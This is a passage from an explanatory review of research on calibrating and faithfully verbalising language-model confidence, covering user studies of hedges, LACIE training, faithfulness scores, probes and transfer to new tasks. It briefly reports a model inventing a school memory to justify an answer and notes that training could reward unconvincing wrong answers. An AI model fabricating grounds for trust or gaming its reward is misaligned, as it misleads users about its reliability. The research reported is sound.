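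Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates of whether the model was right, but it did not improve these decisions. When people suspected an answer was wrong, they still didn't know the right one.

A hedge should be more useful to someone who can check the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. By design, half the answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with one, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…").

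| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | People's accuracy | Desire to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine percentage points, which is good evidence that hedges can improve decisions. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Participants' comments suggest a possible reason. People who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to the question or the available information.

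Still, the people without any AI answers did at least as well as every other group. Of these people, 93% said they had searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong, 33% of the people who saw its unhedged answers got the question right, compared with 65% of those without AI answers. Hedges thus only partly made up for the harm done by wrong answers. These results don't show that people are generally better off without AI, because an AI that was right more often would have compared better.

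Hedges also encouraged checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

More detailed warnings can increase people's reliance on an AI instead of reducing it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with human participants, compared uncertainty information about individual tokens, relations within the answer, and the answer as a whole. Token-level information made people agree with the AI more often, and the paper concludes that such detail can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors. Relation-level information did not increase agreement, but it made people less likely to click links or search the web. They may have treated the AI's own account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking. Developers who attach a score to every sentence of a long answer should test for these effects.

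### Training a model against a simulated listener

A developer can train a model directly to help readers accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) does this with a second model that acts as a listener. Band and colleagues' method also uses a simulated reader, but it rewards accurate forecasts, whereas LACIE uses a simpler decision to accept or reject an answer.

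To create the training data, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had Mistral-7B write ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Software extracted the short answer from each reply and compared it with the answer key. Another copy of Mistral-7B, the listener, then gave a probability of accepting each reply. The researchers instructed the listener to ignore prior knowledge of the subject, but it had difficulty doing so. They therefore replaced the answer in each reply with a placeholder, so that the listener's probability would be based on the rest of the text. They counted a reply as accepted if the listener's probability was above 0.66, the median.

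They then compared replies to the same question. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for best, followed by right answers that it rejected and then wrong answers that it accepted. They used the resulting pairs of preferred and less preferred replies, about 14,000 in all, for direct preference optimization.

A model could in principle do well under this ranking by giving wrong answers unconvincingly, as it could with the Brier reward alone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking favours calibration over correctness. In practice, accuracy stayed about the same on the questions the models still answered, perhaps because the training was short and used replies the models had already written.

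The three trained models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. With the listener's probability of accepting an answer as the confidence score, Mistral-7B's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Across the three models, AUROC rose by an average of 21 points, and it was 13 points higher than when the models were trained only to prefer right answers to wrong ones. But the same listener had helped create the training data, so the models might have learned to suit the way that particular listener judges answers.

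An experiment with people suggests that the trained models did learn something more general. Five crowdworkers played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected answers from a "teammate", which was Mistral-7B either before or after training. The analysis left out questions whose answers the workers already knew.

| Teammate's answer | Workers' decision | Before training | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
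| Right | Accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right | Rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 10 | 24 |

The workers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost the same number of right ones. They made the right decision on 69% of the trained model's replies, up from 52% before training. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used trivia, and the workers did not have to act on the answers they accepted.

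Some of the improvement may come from replies that gave no answer. LACIE raised Mistral-7B's abstention rate on trivia questions from 1% to 25%, although every reply in the training data contained an answer. Saying "I don't know" may be a stronger version of the hedging that the training rewarded. The model tended to abstain on questions it had usually got wrong before training, which is useful, but it also abstained on some it had got right. For example, it correctly named "Upside Down" as a number one single by Diana Ross before training, but afterwards replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

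The increase was much smaller for chat versions of the larger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model abstained on 5% of questions, up from 2%.

### Tone, detail and claims of expertise

LACIE also changed how the model sounded when it wasn't hedging. A listener can respond to an authoritative tone, a relevant detail or a claim of personal experience as well as to "I'm sure". The simulated listener judged each whole reply, so any of these implicit signals could affect its decision and therefore which reply the training favoured. Training on a fixed list of hedging phrases would not change these signals.

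Before training, Mistral-7B often invented reasons to trust its answers. When it gave the date of the Pearl Harbor attack, for example, it claimed to remember reading about it in school. After training, it gave the right month with 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues labelled 100 replies by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found that the trained model hedged more on wrong answers and gave more detail with right ones.

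A more confident tone is appropriate when the answer is right, but the researchers acknowledge that users may find some of these replies rude. Training could also favour replies that combine a right answer with a convincing but false detail, because the software checked only the short answer. People also trust longer explanations more, so they might believe the false detail too.

### Do people want a model that hedges?

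Even if hedges improve decisions, developers may worry that users prefer a confident assistant. Kim and colleagues found some support for this worry. First-person hedges improved accuracy the most but lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar dislike of hedging in datasets of human preferences that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts that people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked confidence. But the chosen and rejected texts could also differ in content. When the researchers tested nine models on exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the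 time and confident ones 53%. If the preference data were similar, people may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse.

Other evidence suggests that hedging does not always put people off. In Kim and colleagues' study, impersonal hedges did not reduce people's desire to use the system, and neither kind of hedge reduced their belief that it was competent and honest. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. A single rating may also miss the harm done by an AI's confident mistakes, since people in the capitals game continued to make worse choices long after those mistakes had stopped.

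The main reply to the objection is that hedges are useful only if they vary with accuracy. As Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that hedges every answer equally gives no information about which ones to doubt. Users would have good reason to ignore those hedges or find them annoying.

Kim and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this, because they assigned hedges at random and accuracy still improved. The explanation is probably that their AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution helped. Within the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, random hedges would change their accuracy by:

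0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 12 ≈ −9 percentage points

First-person hedges raised readers' accuracy by 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right, so the same calculation gives a net loss of about 2 points. Hedging only the wrong answers would keep the 8-point gain without the 3-point loss.

No current model can perfectly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. If it hedged the doubtful answers instead, readers could check them.

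## Does the stated confidence reflect the model's own uncertainty?

The earlier sections evaluated stated confidence against an answer key or by how readers used it. A model can do well on those tests without basing its confidence on its own answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about capital cities right and 40% of questions about remainders, and always states 90% for capitals and 40% for remainders. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, and with equal numbers of each kind of question its AUROC is 0.77. But when asked for the capital of Australia, it would state 90% whether it answered "Canberra" or "Sydney", even if it answered "Canberra" in 19 attempts out of 20.

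Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, imagine a model that has learned a false claim from conspiracy forums and is very confident in it. To be calibrated, the model would have to hedge the claim heavily, which would understate its confidence. They call a reply faithful if the confidence its wording conveys matches the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right.

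Calibration and faithfulness to the model's own uncertainty can require different training targets. The faithful target is how often the model gives an answer, without any correction. Hager and colleagues correct these frequencies to improve calibration, which makes the target somewhat less faithful.

### Could the model be imitating a calibrated speaker?

Lin and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they trained GPT-3 to express uncertainty in words. They define an honest model as one that can communicate everything it represents internally and never misrepresents it. They concede that calibration doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model could imitate a calibrated person without having the same "beliefs". They consider this unlikely for a model calibrated on diverse questions, and GPT-3 could not have done well on their arithmetic tests by copying people's doubts.

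However, GPT-3 could have learned from the training examples to imitate a speaker who knows how often GPT-3 succeeds at each type of question. Every answer in a sub-task had the same target confidence, so GPT-3 could have matched the targets perfectly while ignoring its answers. Lin and colleagues' checks on simple heuristics rule out only the crudest version of this explanation.

Cacioli's experiment with Gemma leaves the same question open. The control with shuffled targets showed that Gemma had learned more than a format, but it could have matched the real targets just by recognizing hard questions. Cacioli also compared questions of similar difficulty, where AUROC should still have risen if Gemma was judging its individual answers. AUROC fell by 0.23 on questions of medium difficulty and rose by 0.18 on hard ones, though the margin of error for the rise included zero.

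The imitation objection therefore has some force against both experiments. GPT-3 and Gemma learned which questions they tend to get wrong, which is useful, but the results don't show that their confidence depended on the particular answer. Yona and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained to be faithful could take a similar shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. They want tests of whether a change in the model's internal state changes its wording, and they also mention comparisons between models. If a second model could predict the first one's confidence just as well from the question and answer, there would be little reason to think the first was using information about its own state.

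### How to score faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva divide a reply into assertions A₁ to Aₙ and compare two numbers for each:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ |decisiveness(Aᵢ) − confidence(Aᵢ)|

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the assertion being true, judging only by the reply. Confidence is the model's intrinsic confidence, estimated as the share of 20 more sampled answers to the same question that do not contradict the assertion. A language model acts as the judge for both numbers.

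For example, suppose a model replies, "The Suez Canal is in Egypt, and I think it opened in 1869." The first assertion has a decisiveness of 1, and no sampled answer contradicts it, so its confidence is also 1 and the gap is 0. Suppose readers take "I think" to mean 70%, and 8 of the 20 sampled answers give a different year. The second assertion then has a decisiveness of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.6, so the gap is 0.1. The reply's faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.95.

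Without "I think", the second assertion would have a gap of 0.4 and the score would be 0.8. Adding "I think" to both assertions would also give 0.8, because the first would then have a gap of 0.3. The score penalizes unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones. It doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so if every sample gave 1896, stating "1896" with complete confidence would score 1 even if that were wrong.

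Only contradictions lower an assertion's confidence. If some samples say that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and others say Honolulu, the model counts as certain. Kuhn and colleagues' method would treat these as different answers, because being born in Hawaii doesn't imply being born in Honolulu. Vague assertions therefore get high confidence, since few samples will contradict a date like "in the nineteenth century".

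### What the average score means

Averaging this score over many replies favours models that are usually sure of their answers. A model that always sounds certain gets a score equal to its average intrinsic confidence, which could easily be 0.9. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the replies into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each bin and then average the ten results. This gives replies at 10% confidence as much weight as replies at 90%. A model that always sounds certain now scores about 0.5, which they treat as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

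The 0.5 baseline is too low for some kinds of wording. A model that hedged every reply at 50% would be off by 25 percentage points on average and would score 0.75, even though readers couldn't tell from its wording which answers it favoured. A score above 0.5 may therefore show only that a model hedges more, so it needs to be read alongside the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

The paper tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, all five scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged. When told to hedge if uncertain, most improved little. Gemini Ultra scored highest at 0.70, followed by GPT-4 at 0.63 with examples in the prompt. Even in two of the best cases, the confidence expressed in the model's wording correlated only weakly with its intrinsic confidence.

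These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and the judge may have misread some hedges. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared scores from the same method with people's ratings of hedging phrases and found a correlation of only 0.21, which their revised method raised to 0.67. They then used the revised method to test 16 later models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that these still mostly failed to match their wording to their intrinsic confidence.

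### Training a model to report its own agreement

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which creates training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A smaller model compares each answer with the other nine and calculates the share that do not contradict it.
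3. Software looks up this share in a table of nine hedging phrases, based on Vogel and colleagues' averages.
4. Another language model works the phrase into the answer, or software adds a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
5. The original model trains on the hedged answers.

Suppose seven of the ten answers name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other three name three different people. Each Woody Allen answer agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so it gets "likely". The other three agree with none and get "impossible". The method doesn't require an answer key, because it only compares the answers with each other. All ten go into the training set, so each answer appears there as often as the model originally gave it. This is meant to change the hedges but not the answers.

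Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions about people, films and books, many of them obscure. The table shows the averaged faithfulness score on other PopQA questions.

| Method | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, told to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
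| Trained, hedge within the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The gains are large, but a model that always stated 50% confidence would score about as well. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that outputs its confidence as a number. It scored 0.81 on PopQA even though it never gave a confidence above 80%, which shows that middling values score well on this measure.

Other evidence suggests the hedges do carry information. The trained OLMo 13B used all nine phrases, and its hedges varied between answers to the same question. In one example, it gave "very likely" for Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else* and "almost impossible" for a different answer. If its hedges depended only on the question's difficulty, both answers would have received the same one.

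But the wording can be confusing. In more than half of its PopQA replies, the model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible". Another reply was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," which most readers would take as a denial rather than a weak guess. When the researchers replaced the phrases with another set, from "highly improbable" to "definite", the score was similar, at 0.80, but they had also adjusted the judge's examples to suit the new phrases. The scores therefore show how well the model follows its table, not how readers would understand its wording.

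The training changed the answers only a little. Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question before and after training and grouped them by meaning. The distributions before and after training differed only slightly more than two sets of samples from the untrained model did. OLMo 13B's accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points across three question sets. But the untrained model was more accurate when told to hedge, and the model trained with the hedge inside the answer was 3.0 to 6.6 points less accurate than that version.

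### Prompting instead of training

Liu and colleagues propose MetaFaith, a method that needs no training. One language model uses research on human metacognition (people's awareness of their own thinking) to write instructions that tell another model to reflect on its confidence and include any doubt in its answer. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 models and ten question sets and report improvements in faithfulness of up to 61%. Human judges preferred MetaFaith's replies 83% of the time over those produced by simply asking for hedges.

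Eikema and colleagues consider MetaFaith's typical scores modest and argue that fine-tuning achieves more, but they compared their own method only with an ordinary prompt and a plain request to hedge. MetaFaith has the practical advantage of working on commercial models whose parameters users cannot change.

Liu and colleagues also found that leading methods for improving calibration mostly failed to improve faithfulness and sometimes reduced it. This is experimental evidence that a model can have one without the other, as the conspiracy example suggests.

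### Do a model's hedges have stable meanings?

Faithfulness scores rely on hedges meaning what people take them to mean. But a model could use "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence is about 90%. That would mislead new readers, though software or an experienced user could learn what the model means by it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets to see whether each model's hedges match consistent levels of intrinsic confidence.

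For each model and question set, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing each phrase. They then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, from either the same question set or a different one. They also measured whether the phrases kept the same order across question sets, first with unhedged sentences counted as a phrase, then without them.

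| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The phrases had fairly stable meanings within a question set but less stable ones across sets, where GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For most models, the same phrase, such as "likely", accompanied higher intrinsic confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate.

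Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on new question sets, with an error of 0.12. But its phrases all had similar average confidence, which makes it easy to predict one from another.

Much of the consistent ordering came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences, so for most models, the presence of a hedge indicates intrinsic confidence better than the choice of hedge does. The models may know the phrases well enough. In Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 put phrases in nearly the right order when it was given the probabilities, so it may have more trouble connecting the phrases to its own confidence.

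### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for confidence in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of these numbers. The weights define a direction, and researchers can compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

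Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. They studied three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, both probes worked reasonably well, but the cosine similarity of their directions was below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains good information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence. (Their "faithfulness" means agreement with accuracy, so their results concern calibration more than faithfulness as defined here.)

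Two probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still make similar predictions because the activations are correlated, so the weights are weaker evidence than Miao and Ungar's experiment on changing the activations. When they added or subtracted the direction for stated confidence, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on maths questions ranged from 18% to 86%, compared with 45% without the change. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how much to adjust each stated confidence, which they report improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

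They also compared directions based on the difference between high and low values. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Most of the training methods in earlier sections also have the model answer and rate its confidence in one response. However, the models tested here had not had such training, and methods like RLCR can produce well-calibrated confidence in this format.

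A model's stated confidence can remain distorted after training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but ECE was 0.04 for the probe and 0.09 for stated confidence. Forecasts stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. Since the two distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, the stated numbers had lost little of that information and were mainly on the wrong scale.

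Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had given confidently and replaced each with the true answer, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The models' preference for high confidence scores rose in some cases, fell in others and barely moved in the rest. Zhao and colleagues traced the sharp falls to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model removed 74–79% of the preference for high scores.

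Replacing the output of ten components with an average value reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.02. Its Brier score fell by 0.33, which is about what closing a 57-point gap between confidence and accuracy would achieve by itself (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The change therefore mostly lowered Llama's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, without making it much better at telling them apart.

The selected cases could show either inflated confidence or confidence that faithfully reflects a mistaken belief. If a model strongly favours its wrong answer, a faithful confidence should fall when the true answer replaces it, so the swap alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

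### Does confidence depend on the answer?

The swap directly tests whether a model takes its answer into account when stating its confidence. Cacioli reports that Seo and colleagues (2026) identify the failure to do so as a main cause of overconfidence. Their fine-tuning method, ADVICE, trains models to base their confidence on the answer they gave, which addresses the weakness in Lin and colleagues' targets.

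Cacioli also describes contrasting work by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that models compute a confidence value while generating the answer, store it in the activations next to the answer and retrieve it when asked. This stored value predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did. The two findings are compatible if the stored value depends only weakly on which answer the model gave.

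A model's stated confidence might depend on who gave the answer as well as on what the answer says. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) keeps the question and answer fixed and presents the answer as either the model's or the user's. If confidence depended only on what the answer says, it would be the same in both cases.

### Is agreement a good measure of what a model believes?

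Most faithfulness research relies on agreement among sampled answers. One objection is that agreement depends on how the software samples. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model gives the same answer every time and seems completely certain.

Yona and colleagues note that turning a base model into a chatbot tends to concentrate its output on fewer answers, so its answers agree more often. A chatbot that faithfully reports this agreement may be less informative than one that reports the base model's uncertainty. The researchers regard preserving that uncertainty through training as an open problem.

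Other estimates of intrinsic confidence don't always give the same result. In preliminary tests, Liu and colleagues found that alternatives to agreement matched the models' wording poorly, so they left those alternatives out of their main experiments. That choice could make models look more faithful than they are, because it favours the estimate that best fits the models' wording. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), cited by Cacioli, found that a model's confidence and the consistency of its answers are related but separable.

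Yona and colleagues defend the use of agreement by arguing that it has a clear practical meaning. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might give a conflicting one. A model can in principle report this without being able to tell whether its answers are correct.

Users mostly want to know whether the answer is right, so agreement matters to them mainly as a clue to correctness. It is often a good clue, but it fails when a model repeats the same error every time. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent such errors, and Yona and colleagues argue that only more knowledge can correct them. Training against an answer key can partly address the problem by teaching a model to state less confidence on the kinds of question where its consistent answers are often wrong.

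## How well does trained confidence carry over to new tasks?

Researchers train models on questions with known answers, but people will ask the finished model about other things. The difference between the training questions and the later ones is called distribution shift, and it can take several forms:

- **Subject:** the model trains on trivia and then answers maths questions.
- **Difficulty:** it trains on school problems and then meets competition problems.
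- **Answer format:** it trains to state percentages and then has to use labels or phrases.
- **Language:** it trains in English and then answers in Japanese.
- **Setting:** it trains on single questions and then has to search the web or run code.

Most tests change several of these at once. When a model trained on HotpotQA is tested on school maths, the subject and difficulty change and there are no source paragraphs to read, so it is rarely clear which change caused a bad result.

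### Why difficulty is the hard case

Suppose a model gets 70% of its training questions right and has learned to state 70% confidence on average. It is then tested on new questions and gets only 30% right. If its average confidence stays at 70%, its expected calibration error (ECE) will be at least 0.40. To stay calibrated, it has to lower its average confidence by 40 percentage points without being told that the questions are harder.

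A model's confidence can still match its accuracy on a harder set of questions if the model recognizes which individual questions are hard. Suppose it gets 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones. Its accuracy will be 70% on a training set that is three-quarters easy and 30% on a new set that is one-quarter easy. If it always recognizes the two kinds, it can state 90% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, and its average confidence will fall from 70% to 30% along with its accuracy.

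Now suppose the model recognizes the kind of question only 80% of the time. In training, it is right on 84% of the questions that look easy to it and 44% of those that look hard, so it learns to state 84% and 44% as its confidence. Its ECE on the training questions is 0. In the new set, 35% of the questions look easy and 65% look hard, so its average confidence is 58%. Confidence falls by 12 points but accuracy falls by 40, which raises the ECE to 0.28.

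Wang and colleagues' RLCR model did much the same on maths, where its average confidence fell only about a quarter as much as its accuracy between an easier set and a harder one. Models can also become underconfident, as GPT-3 did when it moved to easier arithmetic.

In the example, AUROC is 0.71 on both sets, so a test of discrimination alone would miss the problem. The problem is fairly easy to fix, because both stated numbers are 28 points too high on the new set, and a developer with enough marked answers from the new task could subtract 28 from each. A low AUROC can't be corrected this way, because the information needed to rank the answers is missing.

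### Results on new question sets

The table covers four experiments: two by Damani and colleagues with Qwen2.5-7B, one by Wang and colleagues with Qwen3-8B, and one by Li and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B. "Familiar" results are for unseen questions of the kind used in training, and "new" results are averages over other question sets.

| Experiment | Method | ECE, familiar | ECE, new | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new |
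|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA to six other sets | Untrained | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness only, with classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths to five other sets | Untrained | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only, with classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
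| | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | Supervised warm-up, then RLCR | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths to eight general sets | Untrained | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| | CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| | RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA to four other sets | Untrained | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
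| | ConfTuner | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The RLCR-trained model had near-perfect calibration on HotpotQA but was much less well calibrated on other questions, which ranged from school maths to obscure facts. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, still about half the untrained model's 0.40, whereas training on correctness alone made calibration on new tasks worse than no training at all. RLCR's AUROC hardly changed, so the model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct about as well as before, but its stated confidence no longer matched its accuracy.

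Damani and colleagues also found that RLCR's confidence became less coherent on new tasks. For each question, they sampled several answers, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up these averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was sometimes confident in answers that contradicted one another. Its confidence still helped in choosing among sampled answers. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy across all seven datasets than an ordinary majority vote.

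The separate classifier did well on familiar questions but much worse on unfamiliar ones. It told right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR on maths but less well on other subjects, so a developer who compared the two only on maths would have picked the worse one for general use.

Wang and colleagues found a larger drop in discrimination. After RLCR on maths, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.82 on maths and 0.69 on general questions. Adding CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE on general questions from 0.312 to 0.182. Across all five of their reinforcement learning methods, ECE on these questions ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without CalibSFT and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. CalibSFT therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward for calibration on new tasks.

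The error of 17 to 19 points is still large, partly because the model was worse at judging difficulty outside maths. With CalibSFT and RLCR, the rank correlation between the model's average confidence and its accuracy was 0.95 across the eight maths sets but only 0.62 across the eight general ones. Learning which kinds of maths were hard for it did little to help the model judge which kinds of trivia were hard.

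CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut ECE on general questions from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less confident overall, which better fit its 46% accuracy, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. This is arguably a poor trade, because a developer can correct a model's average confidence more easily than how it ranks its answers.

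Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train three models on HotpotQA, and both measures improved on new datasets for all three. Their published averages include HotpotQA, while the table covers only the four new datasets. Across these four, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral, and AUROC rose by 8 to 13 points for each model. The gains varied by dataset. Llama's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04 on trivia but only from 0.15 to 0.14 on StrategyQA, whose questions require reasoning steps they don't state. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed at 0.51 after training.

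*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The target for the first was the model's success rate on the question, and the target for the second was whether that answer was right. After training on maths, the method had the best ECE and Brier score of those compared on GPQA (graduate-level science) and TriviaQA, but not on SimpleQA. Using separate targets helped most on unfamiliar questions, where it lowered calibration error on every question set.

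Long texts follow the same pattern, since Band and colleagues' model was much better calibrated on trivia, its training subject, than on biographies.

Figures from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods. RLCR's ECE on new tasks is 0.21 in one experiment and 0.31 in another, but the model, the training subject and the test sets all differ, and HotpotQA is the training set in one and a new set in the other. The untrained models' ECE also ranged from 0.23 to 0.47. Even within Wang and colleagues' paper, RLCR's ECE on general questions is 0.312 in one table and 0.328 in another. Only differences within a single experiment are informative, and even those may not be if they are small.

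### New formats and other models' answers

Trained confidence seems to carry over better to a new format than to a new subject. Li and colleagues trained models to state percentages and then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. On HotpotQA, where only the format was new, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for Llama, from 0.72 to 0.71 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.75 for Ministral. Some loss is inevitable because three labels create more ties than a hundred percentages.

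The trained Llama was less well calibrated when it used hedging phrases than when it gave percentages. Li and colleagues told it to express its uncertainty in the answer's wording and had GPT-4o estimate the confidence conveyed. On HotpotQA, AUROC was 0.72, nearly as good as with percentages, but ECE was 0.16, compared with 0.04 for percentages. The model still tended to hedge more when its answers were wrong, but the strength of its hedges did not match the percentages it had learned. Part of the error may also come from GPT-4o's estimates. On the four new datasets, the trained model's hedges had an average ECE of 0.14, only slightly better than the untrained model's 0.17.

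Wang and colleagues trained separate RLCR models to use different confidence formats from the start. On familiar maths, percentages gave better calibration than three labels. On general questions, labels gave better calibration, with an ECE of 0.24 compared with 0.33 for percentages, but their AUROC was lower, so they were not better overall. With CalibSFT, percentages had the lower ECE on both kinds of question, which suggests that a fine scale helps only if the model has learned to use all of it.

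A model can also learn to rate another model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama on HotpotQA to state confidence in GPT-4o's answers. On the four new datasets, Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.14 for GPT-4o's own ratings. AUROC rose only from 0.57 to 0.60, and nearly all of that gain came from StrategyQA.

One difficulty with this approach is that developers keep training the model that gives the answers. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes CoCal, a separate "companion" that rates a model's answers. When the companion learned from one stage of a model's training and rated answers from another, AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 and ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. The companion also worked on models trained with DCPO. On models trained with RLCR, it helped at an early stage but less consistently later, perhaps because their internal representations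 had changed too much.

### Agents that use tools

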